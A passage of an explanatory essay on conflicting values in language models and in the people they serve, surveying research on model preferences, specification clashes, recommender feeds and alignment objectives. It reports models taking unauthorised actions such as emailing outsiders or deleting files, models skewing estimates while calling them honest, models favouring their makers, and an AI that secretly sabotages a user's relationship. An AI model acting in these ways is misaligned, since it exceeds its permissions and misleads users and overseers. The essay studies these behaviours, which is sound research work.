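Another finding by Mazeika and colleagues points towards conflict. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months, and OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted the future along a hyperbola. Hyperbolas also fitted more capable models better. The researchers took this to mean that such models give considerable weight to the long term. But Ainslie derives conflict between a person's earlier and later selves from the same curve, so a model that ranked everything consistently at any one moment might still reverse its plans. The model might also just be reproducing a pattern from human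 writing, because no time passes for it between questions.

### Changes of order, wording and task

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders of the outcomes produces a 50:50 split in either case, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They support this by showing that utilities fit the models' choices better after the averaging.

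That is reasonable evidence, but a model with conflicting preferences about two outcomes might also default to one letter. Adding a small bonus to one outcome, like the euro for resting, could distinguish between the two explanations.

In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities did stay similar despite many superficial changes. The questions could be in any of seven languages, be rephrased, contain typing errors, label the options differently or come in the middle of a long programming task.

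Changes of emphasis can matter much more. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 82 models voted on a dilemma between individual and group interests. Each model saw each of two logically equivalent descriptions 20 times. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to the description that stressed individual risk and 68.8% of answers to the cooperative one. This is only one dilemma, and some model families shifted much more than others. Still, the models resemble the customer who wants whichever food is at the front of the counter, and we don't know which of the two answers is distorted.

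Surveys of models' cultural values have a similar weakness. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether these surveys measure something stable in the model or an artefact of the questionnaire. It concluded that the surveys have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

A model can also be inconsistent about amounts even when its rankings look consistent. If it estimates that somebody would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind and concludes that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. However, the models were judging what a person wants, and a model could do that badly without any conflict among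 its own values.

The most serious challenge to *Utility Engineering* comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who accept its measurements. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, they repeated the procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. It was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three other models compared the entries without knowing which were written for highly ranked outcomes.

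Entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after an explicit plea for effort won 76.8% of the time. The models did respond somewhat to consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

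A model might have these preferences and also a standard of workmanship that keeps them from affecting its translations, just as a conscientious translator wouldn't do worse work because the prize money was going to their second-favourite charity. But such a model is more complicated than an agent that maximises the fitted utilities. If values are the best fit to conduct, the fit has to cover the essays, since they are conduct too. The rankings also don't meet Watson's requirement that values influence action, because they had no detectable effect in these tasks.

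### Errors with no consistent direction

Someone who expects models to become consistent will worry that a capable one might pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' failures look like that. They put each question to a model at least 30 times, in most of their experiments, and split its error into two pieces:

error = bias² + variance

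Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

Suppose we ask a model how the person should spend the evening, and the correct answer is rest. We can write each answer as three numbers, for work, rest and scrolling, with a 1 for the option the model chose and 0s for the others. Rest is (0, 1, 0) and scrolling is (0, 0, 1). The error is the average squared distance of the answers from (0, 1, 0).

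| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always scroll | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half rest, half scroll | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% rest, 10% scroll | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the average answer is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Its squared distance from the correct answer is 0.25 + 0.25, and each individual answer is equally far from the average. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of squared distance, but they got similar results with both.)

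They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, along with Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. When they compared answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than the median had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy, so harder questions taking longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

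Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions. It tended to rise on the hardest questions, but Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

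Some of the rise comes from the measure itself. In the table, a model that makes the same mistake with probability q has an error-incoherence of 1 − q, so its score rises as the mistake becomes rarer, even if nothing else about the model changes. This effect can't explain all the results, because on easy questions the score fell as the models improved. That could happen if the larger models stopped making occasional mistakes but still got the same few questions wrong every time.

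Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence supports this for 2025 models on tasks with clear correct answers. They believe that training had not given these models a seriously wrong objective, and they say that bias could come to dominate where training does give a model such an objective.

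Hägele and colleagues' findings can also be reconciled with *Utility Engineering*. They found that combining several of a model's answers removes variance, and Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers, with the options in both orders, before fitting a utility model. Mazeika and colleagues also asked for single-letter answers, which give a model little opportunity to become inconsistent partway through. A model can have stable average preferences between pairs of outcomes and still act inconsistently over a hundred steps of programming.

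### Why variance is not conflict

The person with the phone is the clearest case of inner conflict we have. Their two parts reach the same bad settlement every time, so they scroll every evening that the app is available. If rest is the correct answer, their error-incoherence is 0, which puts them in the first row of the table.

Another person might want only to rest but press the wrong button one evening in ten. This person is in the third row, with a score of 0.9 and no conflict. Taking the majority choice over 32 evenings would almost certainly eliminate this person's slips, but the first person would still be scrolling.

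Error-incoherence bears mostly on the view that an agent's values are the goals that best fit its behaviour, since scattered behaviour is hard to summarise with any goal. It provides little evidence about whether a model contains opposed parts. It also doesn't test the view that values are what an agent endorses, because the people who wrote the questions chose the correct answers.

We could change that by using the model's own professed standard as the target. Bias would then measure the systematic gap between that standard and the model's behavior, and variance would measure how unreliably the model meets it.

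### Forcing a choice between principles

A more direct way to look for conflict is to give a model two principles it can't satisfy at once. Developers publish documents, often called specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for clashes in OpenAI's specification. They started from a list of more than 3,000 values, drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's costs.

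Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement on a request by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and taking the larger. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 6 and six score 3. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

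Three models then judged whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's specification. The judges found that all five had failed to follow it on 0.7% of the requests where the five disagreed least, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Some of the failures came from conflicting principles. The specification tells a model to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, a model risks breaking one principle by answering and the other by refusing. The judges only moderately agreed with one another, which suggests that parts of the specification are unclear as well as contradictory.

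Disagreement between the twelve models is mainly evidence about the specification, and doesn't show that any one model conflicts with itself. But if values are what an agent endorses, a model trained to endorse conflicting principles couldn't fully live up to its own values, however reliably it behaved. In one example, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues saw a conflict here between the specification's commitment to facts and its commitment to presenting any point of view. The models resolved it the same way each time, so measuring variance in their responses would not have revealed it.

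In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) studied how models behave when they can act. They asked 12 models to summarise a company's confidential documents and write internal logs. The models could also send emails, export documents and alter or delete files. Half of the 128 document sets revealed wrongdoing, such as sales of expired medicine, and the other half looked similar but were innocent. Each model handled each set five times.

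Across all models, the models contacted an outsider, such as a regulator or journalist, in 13.0% of the runs with wrongdoing and 2.8% of the innocent runs, so they were responding to the content. They were also unreliable, because they took some unauthorised action in 19.1% of the innocent runs.

Keluskar and colleagues also tested "abliterated" versions of four open models, from which developers had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. This experiment comes close to isolating one part of an agent from the part that conflicts with it. The figures are the share of wrongdoing runs in which the model contacted an outsider.

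| Model | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 43.4% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 8B | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-Coder 32B | 7.2% | 5.0% |

In Gemma and Mistral, whistleblowing seems to depend on something that safety training added and that works against the instruction to keep to internal logs. This gives only limited support to the view that an agent is made of parts, because nothing similar happened in Llama, and abliteration made Llama and Qwen-Coder more likely to take unauthorised actions overall. The models were also told to decide for themselves when and how to use their tools, so writing to a regulator didn't plainly conflict with their instructions.

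GPT-5-mini took unauthorised actions in only 0.3% of its runs. Keluskar and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's published training method, which ranks instructions by source and puts system instructions above those from users and third parties. A fixed ranking makes behaviour predictable, but we can't tell from the 0.3% whether the model has no competing concern for the public or has one that is always overridden, like the desire for comfort in someone who works every night.

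### What models profess and what they do

GPT-4o's choices in *Utility Engineering* implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues remark that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. If an agent's values are whatever best fits its behavior, the denial is poor evidence of them. But if its values are what it endorses, the denial might be better evidence than the choices, which might reflect a bias.

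In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied gaps of this kind in models released up to mid-2026. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions that, because of a bet, they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it isn't. Another version of the prompt reverses the rule. The bet doesn't affect the true number, so the estimates should be the same in both versions.

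Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause to some degree. In one run, the money went to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. A summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the figures as honest and unaffected by the bet. Qwen models were also biased, but they often wrote that they were aiming for the side of the threshold that helped the good cause.

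The Claude run looks like self-unalignment between endorsement and action, since the model claims to aim for accuracy but something else seems to influence its answer. It also fits Watson's warning that a strong desire can influence a person's judgment while it lasts. But "my honest estimate" could be a stock phrase that doesn't express any commitment to accuracy. In that case, the model would be misleading the user without being in conflict with itself.

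Another task gives us a way to choose between these readings. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade a set of answers that all came from one model but carried the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers with the names of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, but not in Codex, OpenAI's. If a reminder is enough to change the grades, fairness has some hold on what the agent does, as Watson would require of a value. (The agent might also just be obeying an instruction, which is harder to rule out.)

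Models favoured their makers in some cases. When asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability to users who planned to invest in Anthropic than to those who planned to invest in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers both how the model should relate to the company and how it should pursue moral values. These two sets of guidance could conflict when Anthropic's interests are at stake, but an accurate forecast would violate neither.

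The evidence has some weaknesses. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the results can't rank companies fairly, and they describe many of the biases as small. In the giraffe task, they inferred the model's moral preference from the same bias that preference is supposed to explain. They avoided this problem in a task about leisure by first asking models which activities they preferred, then asking them in a separate conversation to choose between two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a tool for choosing randomly, and they mostly presented their choices as random.

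### Models that rate themselves as harmful

A model that recognises its own faults might seem closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such models describe themselves accurately. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then on correct versions of the same material.

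At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were, how often the models chose harmful options when asked what they would prefer to do, and how harmful the models rated themselves. All three scores run from 0 to 1. These are the averages for the trivia models.

| Measure | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmful preferences | 0.92 | 0.09 |
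| Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Before any of this training, the models' behaviour scored about 0.07. Across 15 versions of the models, harmful behaviour correlated with self-ratings (0.79) and with harmful preferences (0.90).

The models described in the middle column behaved harmfully, rated themselves as harmful and said they preferred to act that way. If we accept their answers as endorsement, they resemble the addict who is delighted with his addiction rather than the unwilling addict, and they are aligned with themselves.

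The last column is closer to self-unalignment. After the second round of training, preferences fell by 90% and self-ratings by 77%, but harmful behaviour fell by only 39%. The gap was largest in the smaller models, which described their intentions as good but still gave harmful answers. The full-sized trivia model returned almost to where it started. The scores within a column aren't closely comparable, because the behaviour score counts only the worst of ten answers to each prompt.

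It is also unclear whether the self-ratings involve any reflection. Some researchers think that bad examples make a model more likely to write in the voice of a villain, and a villain's lines include both harmful advice and admissions of being evil. In that case, one change would produce both scores, with no part of the model observing another. (Anyone who wanted to calculate a welfare gap for such a persona would first have to show that it is a part of the model and not just a way of writing.)

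Frankfurt asks which of its desires an agent wants to act on, and self-ratings don't answer that question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues came closer by having models compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rank such a future lower when the preference was strong, which looks like wanting to keep their current preferences. Researchers could run the same test on a model that has learned to give harmful advice. If it ranked a future in which it had become harmless above one in which it stayed the same, and then kept giving harmful advice, there would be a much stronger case for calling it an unwilling addict.

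## How an AI should serve a person whose values conflict

Many people who use language models have conflicting values, whether or not the models do. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that every proposal for aligning an AI with a person already handles the person's self-unalignment, usually implicitly. The AI can serve the output of the person's aggregation procedure, serve the person's separate parts, or learn the whole system and scale it up. Kulveit and Hadshar think each approach can go badly wrong, and that it is a mistake to leave the problem to more capable future AIs, because today's assistants already serve people with conflicting values.

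### Serving the output, the parts or the whole

An AI that serves the output treats the person's requests and choices as final, so on the evening with the phone it would queue more videos.

Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of someone who asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant works out that friends, family, sport and art compete with work for this person's attention, and that they would work more if they stopped caring about these things. It may understand that the person doesn't really want this, but it goes ahead because it is serving the request.

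The assistant can do this only if it has learned how the person's mind works. Kulveit and Hadshar expect capable systems to learn this even when their only goal is to win approval. A system could also use that knowledge against the person. In the evening example, guilt keeps the person from resting, so a company whose video app earns money from scrolling has a reason to prolong the guilt, perhaps by showing a reminder of the deadline at eight o'clock.

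An AI that serves the parts would look for a better outcome than the person's own procedure produces. It would push the person to rest, perhaps by locking the screen, because both parts prefer rest to scrolling. Kulveit and Hadshar give an example of how this approach can go wrong. Someone asks an assistant for help choosing a holiday with their partner, and the assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue. It concludes that they stay with him only because they are afraid of living alone, and that they would leave if they thought about it for long enough, so it books somewhere horrible to start a fight between them.

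Much of the problem with the holiday planner is that it acts in secret. Asking whether the person was happy with their partner would have been presumptuous, but the person could then have told it to stick to hotels. Locking the phone is easier to defend, because the person can see what the assistant is doing and, on reflection, ranks rest first.

A large model trained on everything a person writes and does might learn the person's parts, the procedure that aggregates them, and the person's beliefs all at once. What should happen next is often unclear, but Kulveit and Hadshar assume that developers would give all three more computing power. The parts might then reach a compromise, such as working tonight and resting tomorrow.

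The terms of that deal would depend on which parts the model had learned well and which gained most from extra thought. In our example, the career part produces emails, plans and grant applications, while the comfort part produces hardly any text. A model trained on this person's documents could end up with an articulate career part and a crude comfort part, and the deal would reflect that difference more than what the person originally wanted.

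If developers don't choose between these approaches, it can be hard to say whether an AI has served someone well. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people saw this as an obvious failure. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter presumably wanted both to stay married and to get a shocking story, and that he got the story. They use the case to argue that almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some interpretation of what a person with conflicting values wants, not to claim that Sydney was well aligned.

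### Serving clicks

Many social media feeds respond mainly to what users do, ranking posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether such a feed shows people what they say they want.

Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets in a random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

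Overall, users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. So time spent conflicts with stated preferences for political tweets, but the two agree weakly for tweets in general, which is evidence against the claim that people dislike most of what such feeds show them.

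Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that served stated preferences, by picking the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of the twenty or so in the survey. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but it was less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People therefore say they want some of the one-sidedness that critics blame on algorithms. The pool of tweets was small, though, and the algorithm had chosen about half of it, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general.

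Other research has let people choose the values a feed should promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that hedonism and stimulation were the strongest values in participants' ordinary feeds. When the feeds were re-ranked by the values participants chose, the new order had no correlation with the engagement-based order. That suggests engagement is a poor guide to which posts express the values people choose, but it doesn't mean engagement favours the opposite values.

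These gaps can arise without inner conflict. Someone may reply to an infuriating tweet to correct it, and the algorithm will count the reply as interest. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, attributes the gap partly to platforms' commercial incentives and to how little control users have over their feeds. Its participants designed feeds for imagined people, which avoids the temptations of a real feed but may also have encouraged answers that sounded respectable.

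### When the AI can change what the person wants

Milli and colleagues took their measurements at a single point in time, but a feed that people use for years could also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, offers a way to describe this mathematically. A Markov decision process, the usual model for an agent that acts repeatedly, has states, actions and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ, and the reward for an action depends on which θ does the evaluating:

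R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the state it leads to. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and would give the first one a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, who gives each later one a reward of 100. If the AI adds up his evaluations as he makes them, over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

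−100 + 100(H − 1)

This is 0 for two steps and positive for three or more. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

Making the AI plan only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it would also lead the AI to choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click and only later reduces the user's trust in the system.

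Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on that course |
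| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their preferences on that course | May allow almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Can reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could reach | May allow only inaction |

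Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get a higher reward by flattering them or hiding information.

Serving the person's initial preferences can also leave them with a life they hate, though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but as a poet he would dislike the life and give each further step a reward of −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition would still keep him writing.

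ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious objective. The AI considers only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every version of the person, and picks a Pareto-optimal one from among them.

We can apply the same test to parts of a person that exist at the same time. If the AI does nothing, the person scrolls. Helping them rest passes, because both parts prefer resting to scrolling. Making them work fails, because the comfort part doesn't prefer working to scrolling. The test would also stop the holiday planner, as long as some version of the person still wants to keep the partner. But if Bob were already a believer, the test would stop the AI from helping him stop believing, because the believer would object. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should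 consider whether to build the system at all.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the person's possible reward functions and what would cause each one. A real assistant would have to learn these, so its problem is harder. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of what is optimal.

Most later researchers agree that preferences change, and ask how an AI should be allowed to affect them. Kanwal and Tran, whose constraints we applied to the phone earlier, argue that influence is unavoidable and sometimes right. Schools try to teach children to value fairness, for example, and doctors try to change what addicts want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalisation doesn't solve the problem, since an assistant that aims to satisfy a user's current preferences still treats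 them as fixed. It also points out that the values of whole societies change, sometimes abruptly.

### Deals between strengthened parts

An AI could help the conflicting parts of a person bargain with each other instead of choosing which preferences to serve. One option is to give every part more capacity to think and let them settle the conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar think this might work but could also turn out badly, because nobody knows how different parts would change as their capacity grew.

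A rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 illustrates the risk. Bargainers choose the option with the largest product of gains, where each bargainer's gain is how much more they get than they would if talks failed. The rule suits the evening with the phone because multiplying one part's numbers by a constant doesn't change which option wins.

If talks fail, the person scrolls for two evenings, which is worth 2 to the career part and 6 to the comfort part. Suppose a strengthened career part produces more guilt, which makes scrolling so miserable that each evening is worth −1 to the comfort part instead of 3. The table shows the career part's gain multiplied by the comfort part's gain.

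| Two evenings | Ordinary guilt | Stronger guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Work, rest | 12 × 2 = 24 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Rest, rest | 6 × 10 = 60 | 6 × 18 = 108 |
| Work, work | Comfort part refuses | 18 × 2 = 36 |

With ordinary guilt, the parts agree to rest on both evenings. With stronger guilt, they agree to work on one of them. The career part has only become better at making the alternative unpleasant, without offering a better argument for working. An AI that strengthened both parts equally could still strengthen this ability by accident.

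Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, offers many other procedures. But Kulveit and Hadshar note that it usually assumes members share beliefs, and they know of little work on members who have limited time to think or whose preferences change. The career part and the comfort part might disagree about how tired the person is, and either might change its mind after an hour's thought.

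Markets handle different beliefs better, which is partly why Ngo wanted his coalitions to use them. Kulveit and Hadshar are concerned that the natural currency would be computation, so values that need little computation would get a larger share, or complicated values would come under pressure to become simpler. This could favour the comfort part over the career part, because the comfort part can tell at once whether the person is tired, while the career part has to guess what a panel of reviewers will think of the application. Markets also can't prevent collusion by themselves, which is one reason real markets have regulators.

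Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a machine has to do to be Pareto-optimal for two players who have different beliefs as well as different goals. He proved that there must be starting weights, w₁ and w₂, such that the machine always maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

P₁(o) is the probability, under player 1's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is player 1's expected utility, calculated with player 1's own beliefs. The machine therefore gives more weight over time to the goals of whichever player's beliefs better predict its observations. If the players have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are equal and the weights never shift. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers this special case.

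Both players would agree in advance to reward good predictions with influence. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get by sharing.

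The same thing can happen on the evening with the phone. Suppose an assistant starts by giving the career part twice the weight of the comfort part, so that work beats rest 20 to 16. The career part thinks the chance of rain that afternoon is 40%, and the comfort part thinks it is 80%. If it rains, the weights become 2 × 0.4 and 1 × 0.8, which are equal, and with equal weights rest beats work 12 to 10. If it stays dry, they become 2 × 0.6 and 1 × 0.2, and the person works.

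By its own beliefs, the career part expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 from this arrangement, and the comfort part expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Both prefer it to a coin toss between work and rest, which would give them 7 and 4. But the person rests because it rained, regardless of how tired they are or how urgent the application is.

Kulveit and Hadshar find this arrangement somewhat cruel, because a part's values can disappear if it is bad at predicting the world. For example, if the career part gives each day's actual weather a probability of 0.6 and the comfort part gives it 0.5, the comfort part's relative weight falls by a factor of 1.2 each day, and by a factor of about 237 over 30 days. They add that parts with simple values would have an advantage, because they could spend more effort on prediction.

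The theorem doesn't require anyone to accept such a deal. Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is odd for two parts of one person, since both could look at the same forecast. In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, the parts share a world model, so their weights would stay fixed.

Critch suggests that if a person's priorities shifted towards whichever outlook had predicted events best, they might experience this as discovering the answer to a moral question. The person with the phone might come to believe that they had learned the true value of rest, when one part of them had only gained priority by predicting events better.

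### Following instructions

All of these schemes require an AI to model a person's values in detail. Alexey Turchin, replying to Kulveit and Hadshar, proposed dropping that requirement and returning to "do what I said", with a rule against causing damage. He argued that damage is easier to define than a good life, because death and bodily harm are simpler than what people ultimately want. Humans could write the definition based on existing laws and experiments.

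Kulveit answered that doing what someone said is roughly the same as serving the output of their aggregation procedure. An AI needs a fairly complex model of a person to understand most of their requests, and a capable AI will learn what led the person to make them. Nearly every action carries some risk of damage, so a strict rule against risking damage could forbid the AI from doing anything. Another commenter doubted that damage is easy to define, since people disagree about whether some kinds of surgery harm the body or improve it.

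Turchin replied that a household robot would have learned from a very large dataset which outcomes are good and bad in almost all ordinary situations. That seems right for outcomes like fires and broken bones, but it helps less when a person's instructions conflict. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant could follow either instruction and still be doing what Alice said.

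A designer could handle Alice's case with a rule about timing, like the one in Allcott and colleagues' phone limits. The assistant would let her cancel the diet, but only from the next day. This stops her from cancelling it just because she is hungry now and lets her cancel it if she still wants to after a night's sleep, though it doesn't determine which Alice is right.

Another commenter argued on moral grounds that an AI should want people to make such decisions themselves whenever possible, and should want this for its own sake, because thinking and arguing about values is part of what humans value. This would rule out the holiday planner even if it were right about the relationship, because the person would have lost the chance to work it out.

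An assistant can't always stay out of a conflict between a person's values. If someone is watching videos on their phone at eight o'clock, it has to either play the next one or not, and the way they currently make decisions keeps them on the phone. It could pause and ask whether they would rather rest. That leaves the decision with them, although the timing and wording of the question will affect the answer.

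### Amplifying deliberation step by step

An AI could also help people think better about their own values. One way to do this is iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for supervising powerful AI. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) designed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. They tested it on algorithmic tasks, where it learned complex behaviour efficiently.

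*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. A person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the answers. The person then answers more questions with the improved model's help, and the process repeats. The person with the phone could use it to break a hard question, such as how to divide their evenings, into smaller ones about deadlines, sleep and how well they work when tired.

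Kulveit worries about people whose values conflict from the start. He thinks a process like this can take those values almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He says he and Christiano discussed this many years ago and disagreed.

A crude example shows how it could happen. Suppose the person asks the model three times whether to work or rest, and goes with the majority. Developers then train the model to give each answer as often as the person did. If the model says "work" with probability p in one round, and its answers are independent, the probability in the next round is

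3p² − 2p³

A starting rate of 52% rises to 53% after one round, 65% after five and 99.8% after ten, while a starting rate of 48% falls to 0.2%. If a person is torn almost evenly between work and rest, this process turns a near tie into a nearly absolute rule, and a tiny difference at the start determines which rule they get. The result would be excellent if the question had a correct answer and the model began by getting it right 52% of the time.

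Amplification doesn't have to be that crude. A person who broke the question down properly might find a compromise, and one who noticed the answers becoming more rigid could stop. Noticing is a weaker safeguard if the person changes along with the answers, since after ten rounds of advice they may see nothing wrong with working every night.

Some people would rather not have their values extrapolated. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, worried that a clever enough moral philosopher could lead him from his own values to the conclusion that seagulls should peck out his eyes, so he preferred not to engage with such arguments. Kulveit expects AIs to be much better at making them than MacAskill, but accepts that current AIs already extrapolate people's values a good deal, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

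One reader agreed with Kulveit that extrapolated values can end up anywhere, but thought this mattered little for safety if AIs follow instructions, because people could tell an AI not to extrapolate their values to cases in which they get tortured or killed. This should work in the seagull example, because almost everyone consistently wants to keep their eyes. It would help less in the phone example, because the person might tell the AI in the morning to stop them from scrolling and tell it in the evening to leave them alone.
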